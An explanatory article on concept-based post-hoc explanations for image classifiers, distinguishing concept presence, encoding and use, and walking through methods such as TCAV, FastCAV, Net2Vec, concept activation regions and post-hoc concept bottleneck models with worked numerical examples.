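# Concept-based post-hoc explanations: which human-defined concepts a classifier finds in its input

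## What does it mean for a concept to be present in a classifier's input?

Concept-based post-hoc explanations describe what happens inside a trained classifier in words that people already use, such as "striped", "beak" or "water". A classifier is a program that sorts its input into one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier computes a score for each class ("flamingo", "hen", "carton") and answers with the class that scores highest. The scores don't show what in the image led to the answer, and it can be something irrelevant to the class. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found that the most characteristic feature behind one network's "carton" answers was a grey Chinese watermark across the images.

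These classifiers are deep neural networks, which turn pixels into class scores through a series of layers. Each layer is made of simple units (neurons) that compute new numbers from the numbers in the layer before. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. If a layer has 512 neurons, one can treat its 512 activations as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional activation space, where each photograph has a point. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) writes the classifier as f = g ∘ h, where h turns the input into the activations of a chosen layer and g, the rest of the network, turns those activations into the prediction. Whichever layer is chosen, g depends on the photograph only through the output of h.

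A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the alternative as a model that is explainable by design, with a layer of concepts built into it. A post-hoc method has no such layer to read. If the network wasn't explicitly trained to recognize a concept such as water, the method has to determine whether anything inside the network corresponds to it.

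Definitions of "concept" vary. Poeta and colleagues use the term for any abstraction, from a colour to an idea. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function that maps each input to a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between indicate the degree to which it is present. An advantage of their definition is that it refers only to the input, so whether a photograph shows water does not depend on how a network processes it.

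Concept-based explanations are appealing because older methods mostly highlight pixels. A heatmap over the lower half of a picture shows where the evidence is, but not whether it is water, a reflection or the colour blue.

### One photograph, three claims

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a flamingo in a lagoon "flamingo", and an explanation lists "water" among the concepts behind that label. This could mean that water is in the picture, that the classifier's activations carry information about water, or that the label depends on water. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

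To say that water is present in a classifier's input is to make a claim about the photograph, which people can check without the classifier. They can look at the photograph themselves, or use a label or outline that someone made earlier.

That water is encoded is a claim about a layer. It holds if the layer's activations differ systematically between pictures with water and pictures without. The flamingo photograph can't establish this alone, because a systematic difference needs many pictures. The usual evidence is a probe: a small second classifier that takes the activations as its input, learns from labelled examples to separate water from no water, and then has to do it on pictures it has not met before. (Many methods take from such a probe a concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for the concept.)

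Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that "carrying information" is a very weak requirement on its own. The signal that leaves the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, since the brain eventually works it out from there, but not in a form that can be read in one step. By the same reasoning, the raw pixels "encode" water. Researchers therefore usually require that a linear probe can read the concept. Such a probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights, and compares it with a threshold. In what follows, "encoded" means that a simple probe of this sort can read the concept from a stated layer.

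To say that the classifier uses water is to say that its flamingo score would have been different if the activations had differed only with respect to water. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar condition from the philosophy of language models, Harding's "use criterion" (2023), under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information about that property to do its task. Evidence of use has to come from changing the picture or the activations and then checking the score.

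### Each claim can hold without the next

A concept can be present in the input but missing from the layer under study. Baker and colleagues describe a network trained only to categorise objects. A linear probe can recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers, but not from the output layers or the input pixels, even though the pose is present in the picture. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, since the information may still be present in a format that the probe can't read.

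*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that encodes a concept without using it. Its inputs are three numbers, i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the middle unit. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly on every input, but changing that unit's value from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9 because its output weight is 0.

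Some trained image classifiers come close to that network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied networks whose training images paired a core feature, which should decide the class, with a spurious feature that only tended to accompany it. In some cases the network's answers followed the spurious feature and it scored 0% on its worst group of test images, but a logistic regression could still decode the core feature from its activations.

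The same work used Waterbirds, a dataset well suited to the flamingo question. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes it as birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while in the test set the backgrounds are split evenly. Comparing a classifier's answers for waterbirds on water with its answers for waterbirds on land therefore shows how much it relies on the background. Networks trained on the skewed set relied on the background, but they still encoded the birds' own features almost as well as networks trained without the skew. Ordinary flamingo photographs don't allow this comparison because flamingos and water appear together, so a classifier that relies on the bird will give much the same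 answers as one that relies on the lagoon.

Correlation between concepts also weakens the evidence that a classifier encodes a particular concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes text classifiers built so that their activations did not contain the feature that defines a concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's main task, a probe for it did no better than chance (about 50%), as it should. As the correlation grew, so did the probe's accuracy, because the probe used the main-task feature instead. Similarly, a "water" probe trained on pictures in which the water mostly has birds in it could succeed by detecting birds.

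A classifier can also use a concept that is absent from the picture. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a benchmark study that shares most of its title with the survey by Poeta and colleagues, examined post-hoc concept bottleneck models. These are new classifiers that turn a frozen network's activations into concept scores and predict the class from those scores. For a photograph of an American redstart, the concept ranked most important was "white throat", but the bird's throat is black. Because the model predicts the class from the concept scores, the wrong score contributed to the prediction. The explanation is therefore right about which concept the classifier used but wrong about what is in the photograph.

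### Concepts that people define and concepts that people find

What counts as an error of this kind depends on where the concept came from. People name and specify a human-defined concept before the analysis, through labelled examples, image masks or words. For example, a researcher chooses the concept of water, collects pictures with and without it, and then searches the network for it. A discovered concept is named only after an algorithm has picked out a neuron, a direction or a cluster in the network, when someone looks at the associated images and judges that they look like water. Poeta and colleagues describe this division as symbolic concepts versus unsupervised concept bases, Lee and colleagues as supervised versus unsupervised methods, and Kůr and colleagues as detection versus discovery.

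Fixing the vocabulary in advance requires labelled examples, which are expensive. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, also object that such a vocabulary may miss important parts of what the network computes. For example, the search will not find "watermark" if nobody listed it. Discovery avoids that problem, but it can return features that have no good name, and Lee and colleagues note that people still have to name them by hand.

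A less obvious difference is that a human-defined concept comes with a standard of correctness along with its labels, while a discovered concept has no such standard until someone names it. Baker and colleagues consider a brain area that responds to faces and also to electrical sockets that look like faces. If we treat the area only as a carrier of information, it makes no mistake, since it reliably indicates "face or face-like socket". Its response to the socket is an error only if we assume that its job is to detect faces. Similarly, a neuron that responds to lagoons and to blue awnings makes no mistake about the awnings until someone calls it the water neuron.

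Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), introduced by Dreyer and colleagues, belongs on the discovery side. In its published form, it treats each neuron of a layer as a concept, estimates how much each one contributed to a particular prediction (its relevance), and compares the result with the typical pattern for the class, the prototype. Its scores therefore primarily indicate whether the model uses a concept. Dreyer and colleagues chose relevance over activation because activation shows that a feature is present, while relevance shows how the model uses it for the prediction at hand. But their own flamingo example shows how easily presence and use are confused. One flamingo photograph had more relevance on "water" than the prototype and less on "red color", and they infer that the picture has an unusual amount of water and that the bird is less red than expected. That may be right,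 but the relevances would look the same if the bird were as red as expected and the classifier had relied less on its color for this prediction. *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, a short description of the method by its developers at Fraunhofer HHI, likewise calls features "present" and "missing" when the underlying quantity is relevance.

The field started from human-defined concepts. Network Dissection (2017) compared single channels of a network with regions that people had outlined in images. Net2Vec and TCAV, both from 2018, trained linear models on many units at once, so a concept became a direction instead of a unit. Concept Relevance Propagation (2023) returned to single channels to explain individual predictions. PCX, a 2023 preprint that appeared at a computer vision workshop in June 2024, built on it. Language researchers had meanwhile been training probes. In *Understanding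 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this work peaked in 2016–2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information found in activations. They add that one must still consider carefully what can be concluded from the presence of information.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers often call explanations faithful or unfaithful, but they do not all mean the same thing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja apply the same sense of faithfulness to concepts, calling an explanation faithful if it represents the model's internal computation.

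In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" in a different sense. They call the mapping from activations to concept scores faithful when its scores agree as closely as possible with the true concept labels of the images in the task. This agreement is worth measuring because a bottleneck built on random, meaningless concepts can still reach competitive class accuracy, so accurate class predictions don't show that the score labelled "water" has anything to do with water.

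The same explanation can be faithful in one sense and unfaithful in the other. The concept "white throat" contributed to the prediction for the redstart, although the bird's throat is not white. An explanation that lists the concept is therefore faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but unfaithful by that of Schmalwasser and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation must also work when the model is mistaken, but the other definition requires those labels. From here on, "faithfulness" means the match between an explanation and the computation that produced the prediction, and "concept accuracy" means agreement with the true labels. Papers that use "faithful" for concept accuracy are flagged.

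Agreeing on what a word means does not settle how to measure it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, even though all the tests are aimed at the computation. Two of these tests come from work on text. Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks that the score holds up, while comprehensiveness deletes those features and checks that the score falls. Suppose a classifier gives "flamingo" its full score for pink plumage together with long legs, or for a bent bill together with water, and the photograph shows all four. An explanation that names plumage and legs passes the sufficiency test perfectly but fails the comprehensiveness test, because bill and water keep the score up after the deletion. An explanation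 that names plumage and bill fails the sufficiency test, because those two features are not enough for a flamingo, but passes the comprehensiveness test, because the remaining legs and water are not enough either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by what the explanation is for.

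## How is a human-defined concept located inside a trained classifier?

People can specify a concept with labelled photographs, outlines, a measured quantity or just words, and the calculation that locates it depends on which they use. The result is usually a concept vector, which has one number for each activation in a layer of the classifier.

### From labelled photographs to a direction

Most methods start from a probe dataset, a collection of examples with and without the concept. The researcher runs every example through the frozen network and records the activations of one layer, which gives two clouds of points in activation space, one for the examples with the concept and one for those without it (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022, *Concept Activation Regions*). Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors built from such datasets, together with TCAV, a test of whether class scores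 are sensitive to a concept.

The next step is to fit a linear classifier that separates the two clouds of activations. This is usually a support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary so that the gap between it and the nearest points is as wide as possible. Fitting it means finding weights w and a constant b such that w · a + b, where w · a is the weighted sum of the activations a, is positive for examples with the concept and negative for examples without it. The concept vector is w, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the concept's side of it. If the linear classifier can't separate the two groups accurately, the usual conclusion is that the layer hasn't learned the concept, and there is no point in using the vector.

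A simpler estimator needs no fitting. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) for pictures with stripes and (1, 1) for pictures without. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), so on average stripes raise the first neuron's activation by 2 and do not change the second neuron's. Only the direction matters for most purposes, so researchers often rescale the vector to length 1, which here gives (1, 0).

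Whether a linear classifier would find the same direction depends on how the activations vary within each group. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical relative of the SVM, uses the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two group averages and Σ is the matrix of the neurons' variances and covariances within the groups. If both neurons vary equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the difference, and the direction is still that of (2, 0). But if each neuron has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, perhaps because both also respond to brightness, the direction is that of (2, −1).

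The second neuron now has a negative weight even though stripes make no difference to its average activation. This is because it tracks brightness, so subtracting half of its activation from the first neuron's removes some of the variation unrelated to stripes. If the activations are normally distributed and the threshold lies midway between the groups, the difference vector misclassifies about 16% of pictures and Fisher's direction about 12%. The classifier's vector is therefore better for detecting stripes but worse for describing their effect on the layer, because anyone who reads it as that effect will wrongly conclude that stripes lower the second activation.

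### What FastCAV changes

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the SVM with averages. It subtracts the mean activation of all examples (the overall mean) from the mean activation of the concept examples, then rescales the result to length 1. In the stripes example, with equally many pictures in each group, the overall mean is (2, 1). Subtracting it from the striped pictures' mean, (3, 1), gives (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of the two group means. The directions also match when the groups differ in size, because group sizes affect only the vector's length before rescaling. The boundary passes through the overall mean, so a picture counts as striped if its first activation exceeds 2.

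FastCAV is meant to reduce the computation needed to find concept vectors. The layers that researchers want to examine have become very large. The last layer they consider in EVA-02-L/14, a recent vision model, has 1,049,600 activations per image. Researchers also usually recompute each concept vector against many random sets of negative examples to test whether the result is statistically significant. FastCAV needs a single pass over the examples, while an SVM improves its boundary over many steps.

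Schmalwasser and colleagues also give a reason why averages might do as well as an SVM. If both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread in every direction, Fisher's discriminant points along the difference of means, as in the first version of the stripes example. Shashua (1999) showed that Fisher's discriminant agrees with the SVM when it is computed from only the support vectors, the examples that determine where the SVM's boundary lies. In a layer with far more activations than there are examples, most examples become support vectors, so restricting the method to them matters little. The difference of means and the SVM then give the same direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues call the assumptions strong, and the brightness example violates one of them.

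The case for FastCAV depends mainly on how closely it matches the SVM in practice. The comparison covered eight image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each concept vector used 60 concept images and 60 random ones, and the random set was redrawn 30 times. On Inception-v3, the quickest case for both methods, one vector took 0.4 seconds with FastCAV and 44.7 seconds with the SVM. On EVA-02-L/14, it took 6.1 and 301.6 seconds. The average speedup was 46.4 times. For one network, the SVM runs exceeded four days, so the methods could not be compared. In the other seven, FastCAV separated concept images from random images with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.95, and the SVM with 0.81 to 0.93. FastCAV was slightly more accurate in six of the seven, by margins far smaller than the variation between concepts and layers.

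The two methods produced similar but not identical directions. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.81 to 0.90, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. These values correspond to angles of roughly 36 to 26 degrees, which are small for a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

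The methods differed more when each was compared with itself across the 30 random sets. FastCAV's vectors had an average similarity of 0.60 to 0.83, and the SVM's only 0.22 to 0.45. Some of FastCAV's stability comes from its design. The concept images stay the same in every run, so only the overall mean can change in FastCAV's calculation, whereas the SVM learns a new boundary each time with a partly random optimiser. A stable vector can still be wrong if the concept images share some feature other than the concept.

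The results were similar for chest X-rays, where the concepts came from mentions in radiologists' reports. FastCAV and sparse logistic regression, another linear classifier, both reached an accuracy of 0.72, and the SVM reached 0.71. FastCAV took 0.006 seconds per vector, compared with 6.37 for sparse logistic regression and 0.44 for the SVM. All three accuracies are low for a yes-or-no question. Either the layers hold these findings in a form that a flat boundary can't separate well, or the labels taken from the reports are noisy.

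### From outlines: Net2Vec

A label such as "contains water" doesn't give the water's location, but if people have outlined the water in the image, a method can use the outline too. Convolutional networks preserve position because a layer's activations form a stack of feature maps, one per channel, and each map is a coarse grid over the image. Net2Vec, by Fong and Vedaldi, fits a combination of these maps to the outlines. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) builds on Net2Vec and describes the calculation.

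The method gives each channel one weight, multiplies the channel's map by that weight, adds up the weighted maps, and enlarges the result to the size of the drawn mask. A sigmoid function then converts each pixel's value to a number between 0 and 1, and pixels above 0.5 count as water. Training adjusts the channel weights until the predicted masks match the drawn ones as closely as possible over the whole dataset. Because most concepts fill only a small part of a picture, training gives the concept's pixels more weight than the others. If water covers 10% of a photograph, its pixels get a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.1. Without this adjustment, a mask with no water would be correct for 90% of the pixels.

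The list of channel weights is the concept vector. In a layer with 256 maps of 14 by 14 cells, it has 256 entries, one per channel, rather than one for each of the 50,176 activations. The same vector therefore has to work equally well wherever the water is in the picture. Weights can be negative. If one map responds to anything blue and another to sky, subtracting the second from the first leaves blue things that aren't sky. Fong and Vedaldi found that adding concept vectors gives roughly what the words suggest. For instance, the vector for "tree" is close to the sum of the vectors for "wood" and "green".

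Mikriukov and colleagues compared combinations of channels with a single channel, which is how Network Dissection represents a concept. The comparison covered 19 kinds of object (people, vehicles and animals) in six networks, using 3,212 outlined instances. They scored each method by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and drawn masks divided by the total area the two masks cover. In the last layer they tested, the single-channel method averaged between 0.19 and 0.23, depending on the network. A version of Net2Vec limited to 16 channels averaged 0.23 to 0.32, and the full version 0.48 to 0.59. Most of the information these layers contain about a car or a cat is therefore spread over far more than 16 channels, which is a good reason to look for directions rather than a "car neuron".

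### From measurements: regression concept vectors

Some concepts are a matter of degree. A pathologist cares how large the cell nuclei in a tissue sample are, and sorting slides into "large nuclei" and "small nuclei" would lose that information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller proposed regression concept vectors for such concepts in 2018 and applied them to nuclear area, texture and other concepts in images of breast cancer tissue.

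The procedure replaces the linear classifier with a linear regression. For each image, the researcher measures the quantity and records the layer's activations a, then finds the weights w and constant b for which w · a + b comes closest to the measurements across all images. The weights form the concept vector, which points in the direction in which the predicted quantity grows fastest. For example, if four images have activations (1, 1), (1, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 2), and average nucleus areas of 30, 30, 50 and 50 square micrometres, the regression gives w = (10, 0) and b = 20. Each extra unit of the first activation therefore raises the predicted area by 10 square micrometres, and the second activation has no effect. The researcher checks the vector by measuring how well the regression predicts the area on new images, instead of how often a linear classifier is right.

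A medical quantity can also be turned into yes-or-no concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar studied a network that predicts whether a man will die of prostate cancer, trained on records from a cohort of 171,942 patients. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5, but the network was not given the grade. Crabbé and van der Schaar treated each grade as a separate concept, with 250 patients who had it and 250 who didn't. A classifier that used the network's activations could distinguish the two groups with 90% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the network had implicitly identified the grades. But doctors compute the grade from two Gleason scores, and both were inputs to the network. The accuracies would be stronger evidence if the same kind of classifier did worse on the raw inputs.

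### From words

Collecting photographs or outlines for each concept is slow, and vision-language models make it possible to avoid this step. CLIP, the best known of these models, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that a picture and its caption end up close to each other in a shared space. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) feed the word "stripes" to the text encoder and use the output as the concept vector, without using any pictures.

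This works only if the activations under study come from CLIP's own image encoder. A vector from the text encoder gives coordinates in CLIP's space. Those coordinates are meaningless in the activation space of an ordinary bird classifier, which usually has a different number of dimensions. Later methods by Moayeri and colleagues (2023) and Huang and colleagues (2024), mentioned by Schmalwasser and colleagues, therefore map the text-based vectors into the chosen network's activation space.

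Using a text encoder instead of example images removes a check on whether the vector corresponds to the concept. With a probe dataset, poor separation between the two groups of examples suggests that it doesn't. A text encoder returns a vector for any word, including words for things that the image encoder can't recognise. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue whitish veil", a sign that dermatologists look for in melanoma. Checking whether a particular word has this problem still requires labelled images.

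Another approach uses words to produce the labels, then computes concept vectors from them as usual. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of phrases that describe each class, such as "floppy ears" or "yellow beak". It generates the list with a procedure from an earlier method, Label-Free CBM. GroundedSAM, a model that finds and outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches the images of the class for each phrase. *ConEx* drops phrases that GroundedSAM finds too rarely, and a further check measures how well the outlined parts cover the whole object. For each remaining concept, the concept vector is the difference between the average activations of its segments and those of segments showing other concepts.

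When a convolutional network processes a cut-out beak, it also reacts to the edge of the cut. To avoid this, Elisha and colleagues pass the mask through the network along with the image and keep, at each layer, only activations that derive from pixels inside the mask. For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, they average the activations of the patches that overlap the segment. The choice of negative examples also affects what the vector means. A vector that picks out birds in general might be enough to separate beaks from random photographs, but not from wings and tails.

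They describe this as automatic concept discovery, but the method starts with words and then searches the network for matching concepts. In that respect the concepts are like human-defined ones, and there is a standard for judging whether "yellow beak" is correct. However, no person checked the labels, so if GroundedSAM regularly outlines orange beaks as yellow, the concept vector will reproduce that error.

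### When one direction is not enough

All of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. A classifier learns to separate its classes, and Crabbé and van der Schaar use a simple case to show why this needn't separate the concepts. A network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows might place the four classes at the corners of a square, with tigers around (3, 3), zebras around (1, 1), lions around (1, 3) and cows around (3, 1). A straight line can separate any one corner from the rest, so each class is easy to identify, but the striped animals are at opposite corners. The average of tigers and zebras is (2, 2), and so is the average of lions and cows, so the difference vector is (0, 0). A linear classifier for stripes does little better, because any line puts at least one of the four groups on the wrong side.

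The concept is still there, because every point near a striped animal is striped. They therefore represent a concept by a region instead. They define a concept density for each point in activation space, which is its average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to the examples without. Closeness is a number that shrinks with distance. If it equals e to the power of minus the squared distance, then a picture at (2.9, 3) has a closeness of 0.99 to the tigers and almost 0 to the other three groups, and its concept density is about 0.47. A positive density means that the point is closer on average to examples with the concept than to examples without it. To avoid comparing each new picture with every stored example, they fit an SVM with a non-linear kernel, which draws a curved boundary, and call everything on the concept's side the concept activation region.

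They compared curved and flat boundaries on handwritten digits (with concepts such as "loop"), heartbeats, and photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples for each concept, the curved boundaries classified new examples substantially more accurately than the flat ones, especially in the later layers. They suggest the gap is narrower in early layers because those layers have many more activations than there are examples, so a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of examples.

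Another of their results supports regions as detectors of a concept but leaves open whether regions are better than TCAV at identifying what the classifier relies on. For each class and concept, they computed the share of the class's examples that fall inside the concept's region, and compared it with the share that humans labelled as having the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For TCAV scores, it was 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. They take this as evidence that regions give better explanations. But TCAV is designed to measure whether a class score reacts to a concept, and there is no reason why that should match how common the concept is in the class. For example, all flamingos might have long legs even if the classifier ignores legs.

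A curved boundary also weakens the claim that the layer encodes the concept, at least if encoding means that a linear readout can recover it. This matters most in the last layer before the output, where each class score is just a weighted sum of the activations. In the square of four animals, no such sum can represent "striped". The network can still use the tiger and zebra corners, but it treats them separately. A linear kernel, which gives flat boundaries, was enough for the prostate cancer study.

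### One vector per picture

Mikriukov and colleagues address the same assumption by computing a separate direction for each picture, rather than replacing the direction with a region. They apply Net2Vec's calculation to a training set of one image, so the resulting vector, called a local concept embedding, describes what distinguishes the car in that image from its background. A few thousand such vectors form a distribution whose shape one can examine. If the concept has a single direction, the vectors should form one compact cluster.

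The vectors for a single concept can form several clusters. Mikriukov and colleagues examined six networks and found that the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars in the two object detectors. Only the first two groups appeared in the four image classifiers. They suggest that this is because the classifiers were trained on pictures that mostly show one large object, and because their later feature maps are too coarse for small objects. The vectors for people also formed clusters, such as tennis players, skiers and surfers.

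Training ordinary concept vectors on many random subsets would be very unlikely to find these groups. If 10 of 100 pictures show distant cars, the chance that a random sample of 10 contains at least 7 of them is less than one in a million. In every other sample, the more common pictures obscure them.

The vectors also showed that the concepts "car", "truck" and "bus" overlapped in all six networks. This was partly because some vehicles had been outlined twice, once as a car and once as a truck, and partly because "truck" covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers. Overall, more than 20% of the vectors had a nearest neighbour from a different concept. A single global vector for "car" and another for "truck" would not have shown this overlap.

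One way to test how much a single direction loses is to average the local vectors within each cluster and use the best-matching average to outline the concept. This beat Net2Vec's single global vector in 13 of the 17 layers examined, typically by 0.03 to 0.08 in intersection over union. In the other four, all later layers of transformer-based networks, Net2Vec was ahead by up to 0.10. The clusters' advantage may be smaller than it looks, because choosing the best match for each picture favours them. A single direction seems to be a usable approximation for many purposes, and the local vectors are more valuable for finding out what it misses.

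Each vector contrasts a concept with its surroundings, so two clusters can differ because their surroundings do. The surfers may form a cluster because people look different on a surfboard, or because distinguishing a person from water takes different features than distinguishing a person from a tennis court. Mikriukov and colleagues intend this sensitivity to context, since they want to search for pictures by concept and setting together, but it means that not every cluster is a sub-concept in the everyday sense.

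### From concept vectors to a bottleneck model

Once researchers have vectors for many concepts, they can build a new classifier on top of them. The original concept bottleneck models had to be trained on images with concept labels, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this requirement with the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), which starts from an existing network.

They first collect the concept vectors c₁, c₂, … into a bank. When the vectors come from pictures, they train each one as an SVM on 50 pairs, and the pictures can come from a different dataset than the one used to train the network. They then turn an image's activations a into one number per concept, (a · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖², where ‖cᵢ‖ is the length of the vector. This number measures how far the activations reach in the concept's direction. Keeping the network and the concept vectors fixed, they train a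 linear model to predict the class from these numbers alone. A penalty on the model's weights pushes many of them to zero, so each class depends on a short list of concepts. For the class "rose", the list included "flower", "thorns" and "red".

The loss of accuracy depends on whether the concepts in the bank suffice for the task. On HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions, a bottleneck of eight dermatological concepts scored 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network. (The score is the probability that a random malignant lesion is rated higher than a random benign one.) On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of everyday things, a bottleneck of 170 concepts had an accuracy of 0.520, against 0.701 for the original network. On ISIC, a second skin dataset, the score dropped considerably, from 0.821 to 0.736, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues count this as a match too.

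To recover the lost accuracy, the paper proposes a hybrid that adds a second linear model trained on the raw activations. This brings accuracy on CIFAR100 back up to 0.680. The second model has no concept names attached, so part of each prediction is again unexplained, and the paper acknowledges that this model may dominate when the concept bank is poor. Even without the second model, the concept weights describe only how the new classifier decides, and the original classifier might use other features to reach the same answers.

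The text-based version looks up each class in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and collects its parts, properties, materials and broader categories. "Cat", for example, yields "whiskers" and "sharp claws". CLIP's text encoder then turns each concept into a vector. On CIFAR100, this raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.600, but the number of concepts also rose from 170 to 527, so the gain may come more from the larger vocabulary than from the use of text.

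Label-Free CBM (Oikarinen et al., 2023) is one of two later models that keep the overall design but change the source of the labels. It uses a language model to generate phrases that describe each class. CLIP then scores every training image against every phrase, and a linear layer on top of the network's own activations is trained to reproduce these scores. Because CLIP only supplies the labels, the network can be any image classifier, which removes the restriction on PCBM's text route. The method's weakness is that CLIP compares each phrase with the whole image, so "long pink legs" may score highly for any picture of a flamingo, even one in which the legs are under water.

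VLG-CBM (2024) addresses this by requiring the concept to have a location in the image. A language model again proposes the phrases, but an object detector that accepts free text searches each training image for them and draws boxes around what it finds. A concept is labeled "present" if the detector draws a box for it with sufficient confidence and "absent" otherwise, and the concept layer learns from these labels. For the flamingo standing in deep water, the detector should find no legs, so the label would be "absent". If it draws a box around the reflection instead, the concept layer will learn from an incorrect label.

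## How is one input scored for the presence of a concept?

The linear classifier that supplies a concept vector can also score new inputs. For an input with activations a at the chosen layer, the calculation is

s = w · a + b

where w is the concept vector and b sets the boundary, as in the previous section. The result is a presence score, a number that indicates how strongly the activations point to the concept. Kůr and colleagues describe TCAV's detector in this form: the concept counts as present if s is above 0 and as absent otherwise.

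In the stripes example, the group averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the difference vector was (2, 0). Setting b = −4 makes the boundary pass through the midpoint of the two averages, (2, 1). A new picture with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 − 4 = +1, which is positive, so stripes are classified as present. The second activation is far above its average in both groups, but its weight is 0, so it doesn't affect the score.

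*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of these methods, calls this score the signed distance to the boundary. The score s equals that distance only if the concept vector w has length 1. Otherwise, the distance is s / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the vector's length. Here it is 1 / 2 = 0.5, which matches the difference between the picture's first activation, 2.5, and the boundary, where that activation is 2.

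Some methods drop the constant. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the formula (a · w) / ‖w‖² in their bottleneck model. It gives this picture a score of 1.25 and the average picture without stripes 0.5, with the boundary at 1. Dropping the constant does no harm inside the bottleneck model, because the final layer has its own constant. However, a positive concept score in such a model is not evidence that the concept is present.

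### Why scores for different concepts are not comparable

A raw score can rank pictures for a single concept, but raw scores can't be compared across concepts. A picture that scores +1 for stripes and +3 for water doesn't necessarily show stronger evidence for water, because multiplying both w and b by 10 would raise the stripes score to +10 without moving the boundary. Dividing by the length of w fixes this, but activations still vary more in some directions than in others. The two stripes groups are 2 units apart, so a distance of 0.5 puts the picture halfway from the boundary to the average striped picture. If the two water groups were 20 units apart, 0.5 would be a twentieth of the way to the average water picture. The obvious common scale for comparing concepts is probability.

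### From a score to a probability

Scores are usually converted with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The score of +1 becomes 0.73. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 after conversion gives the same verdict as a cutoff of 0 before it. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) states the condition for a concept vector in this form, with values of at least 0.5 for one group of examples and below 0.5 for the other.

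A score of 0.73 is not necessarily the probability that the picture has stripes, even though it lies between 0 and 1. It would be the correct probability if the two neurons' activations were independent and normally distributed with variance 1 within each group, and half of all pictures had stripes. If the variance were 4, the concept vector and the score would be the same, but the correct probability would be 0.56.

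In the brightness case, where the two neurons have a covariance of 0.5, Fisher's direction classifies the picture as unstriped, while the difference vector classifies it as striped because it doesn't correct for brightness. Scaled so that the sigmoid gives correct probabilities, Fisher's direction is (8/3, −4/3). The picture scores −2.67, which corresponds to a probability of about 6% that it is striped. The probability is low because the second activation is a sign of brightness, and bright pictures tend to have a higher first activation even without stripes. With a second activation of 4, an unstriped picture would have a first activation of 2.5 on average, the same as this picture, while a striped one would average 4.5.

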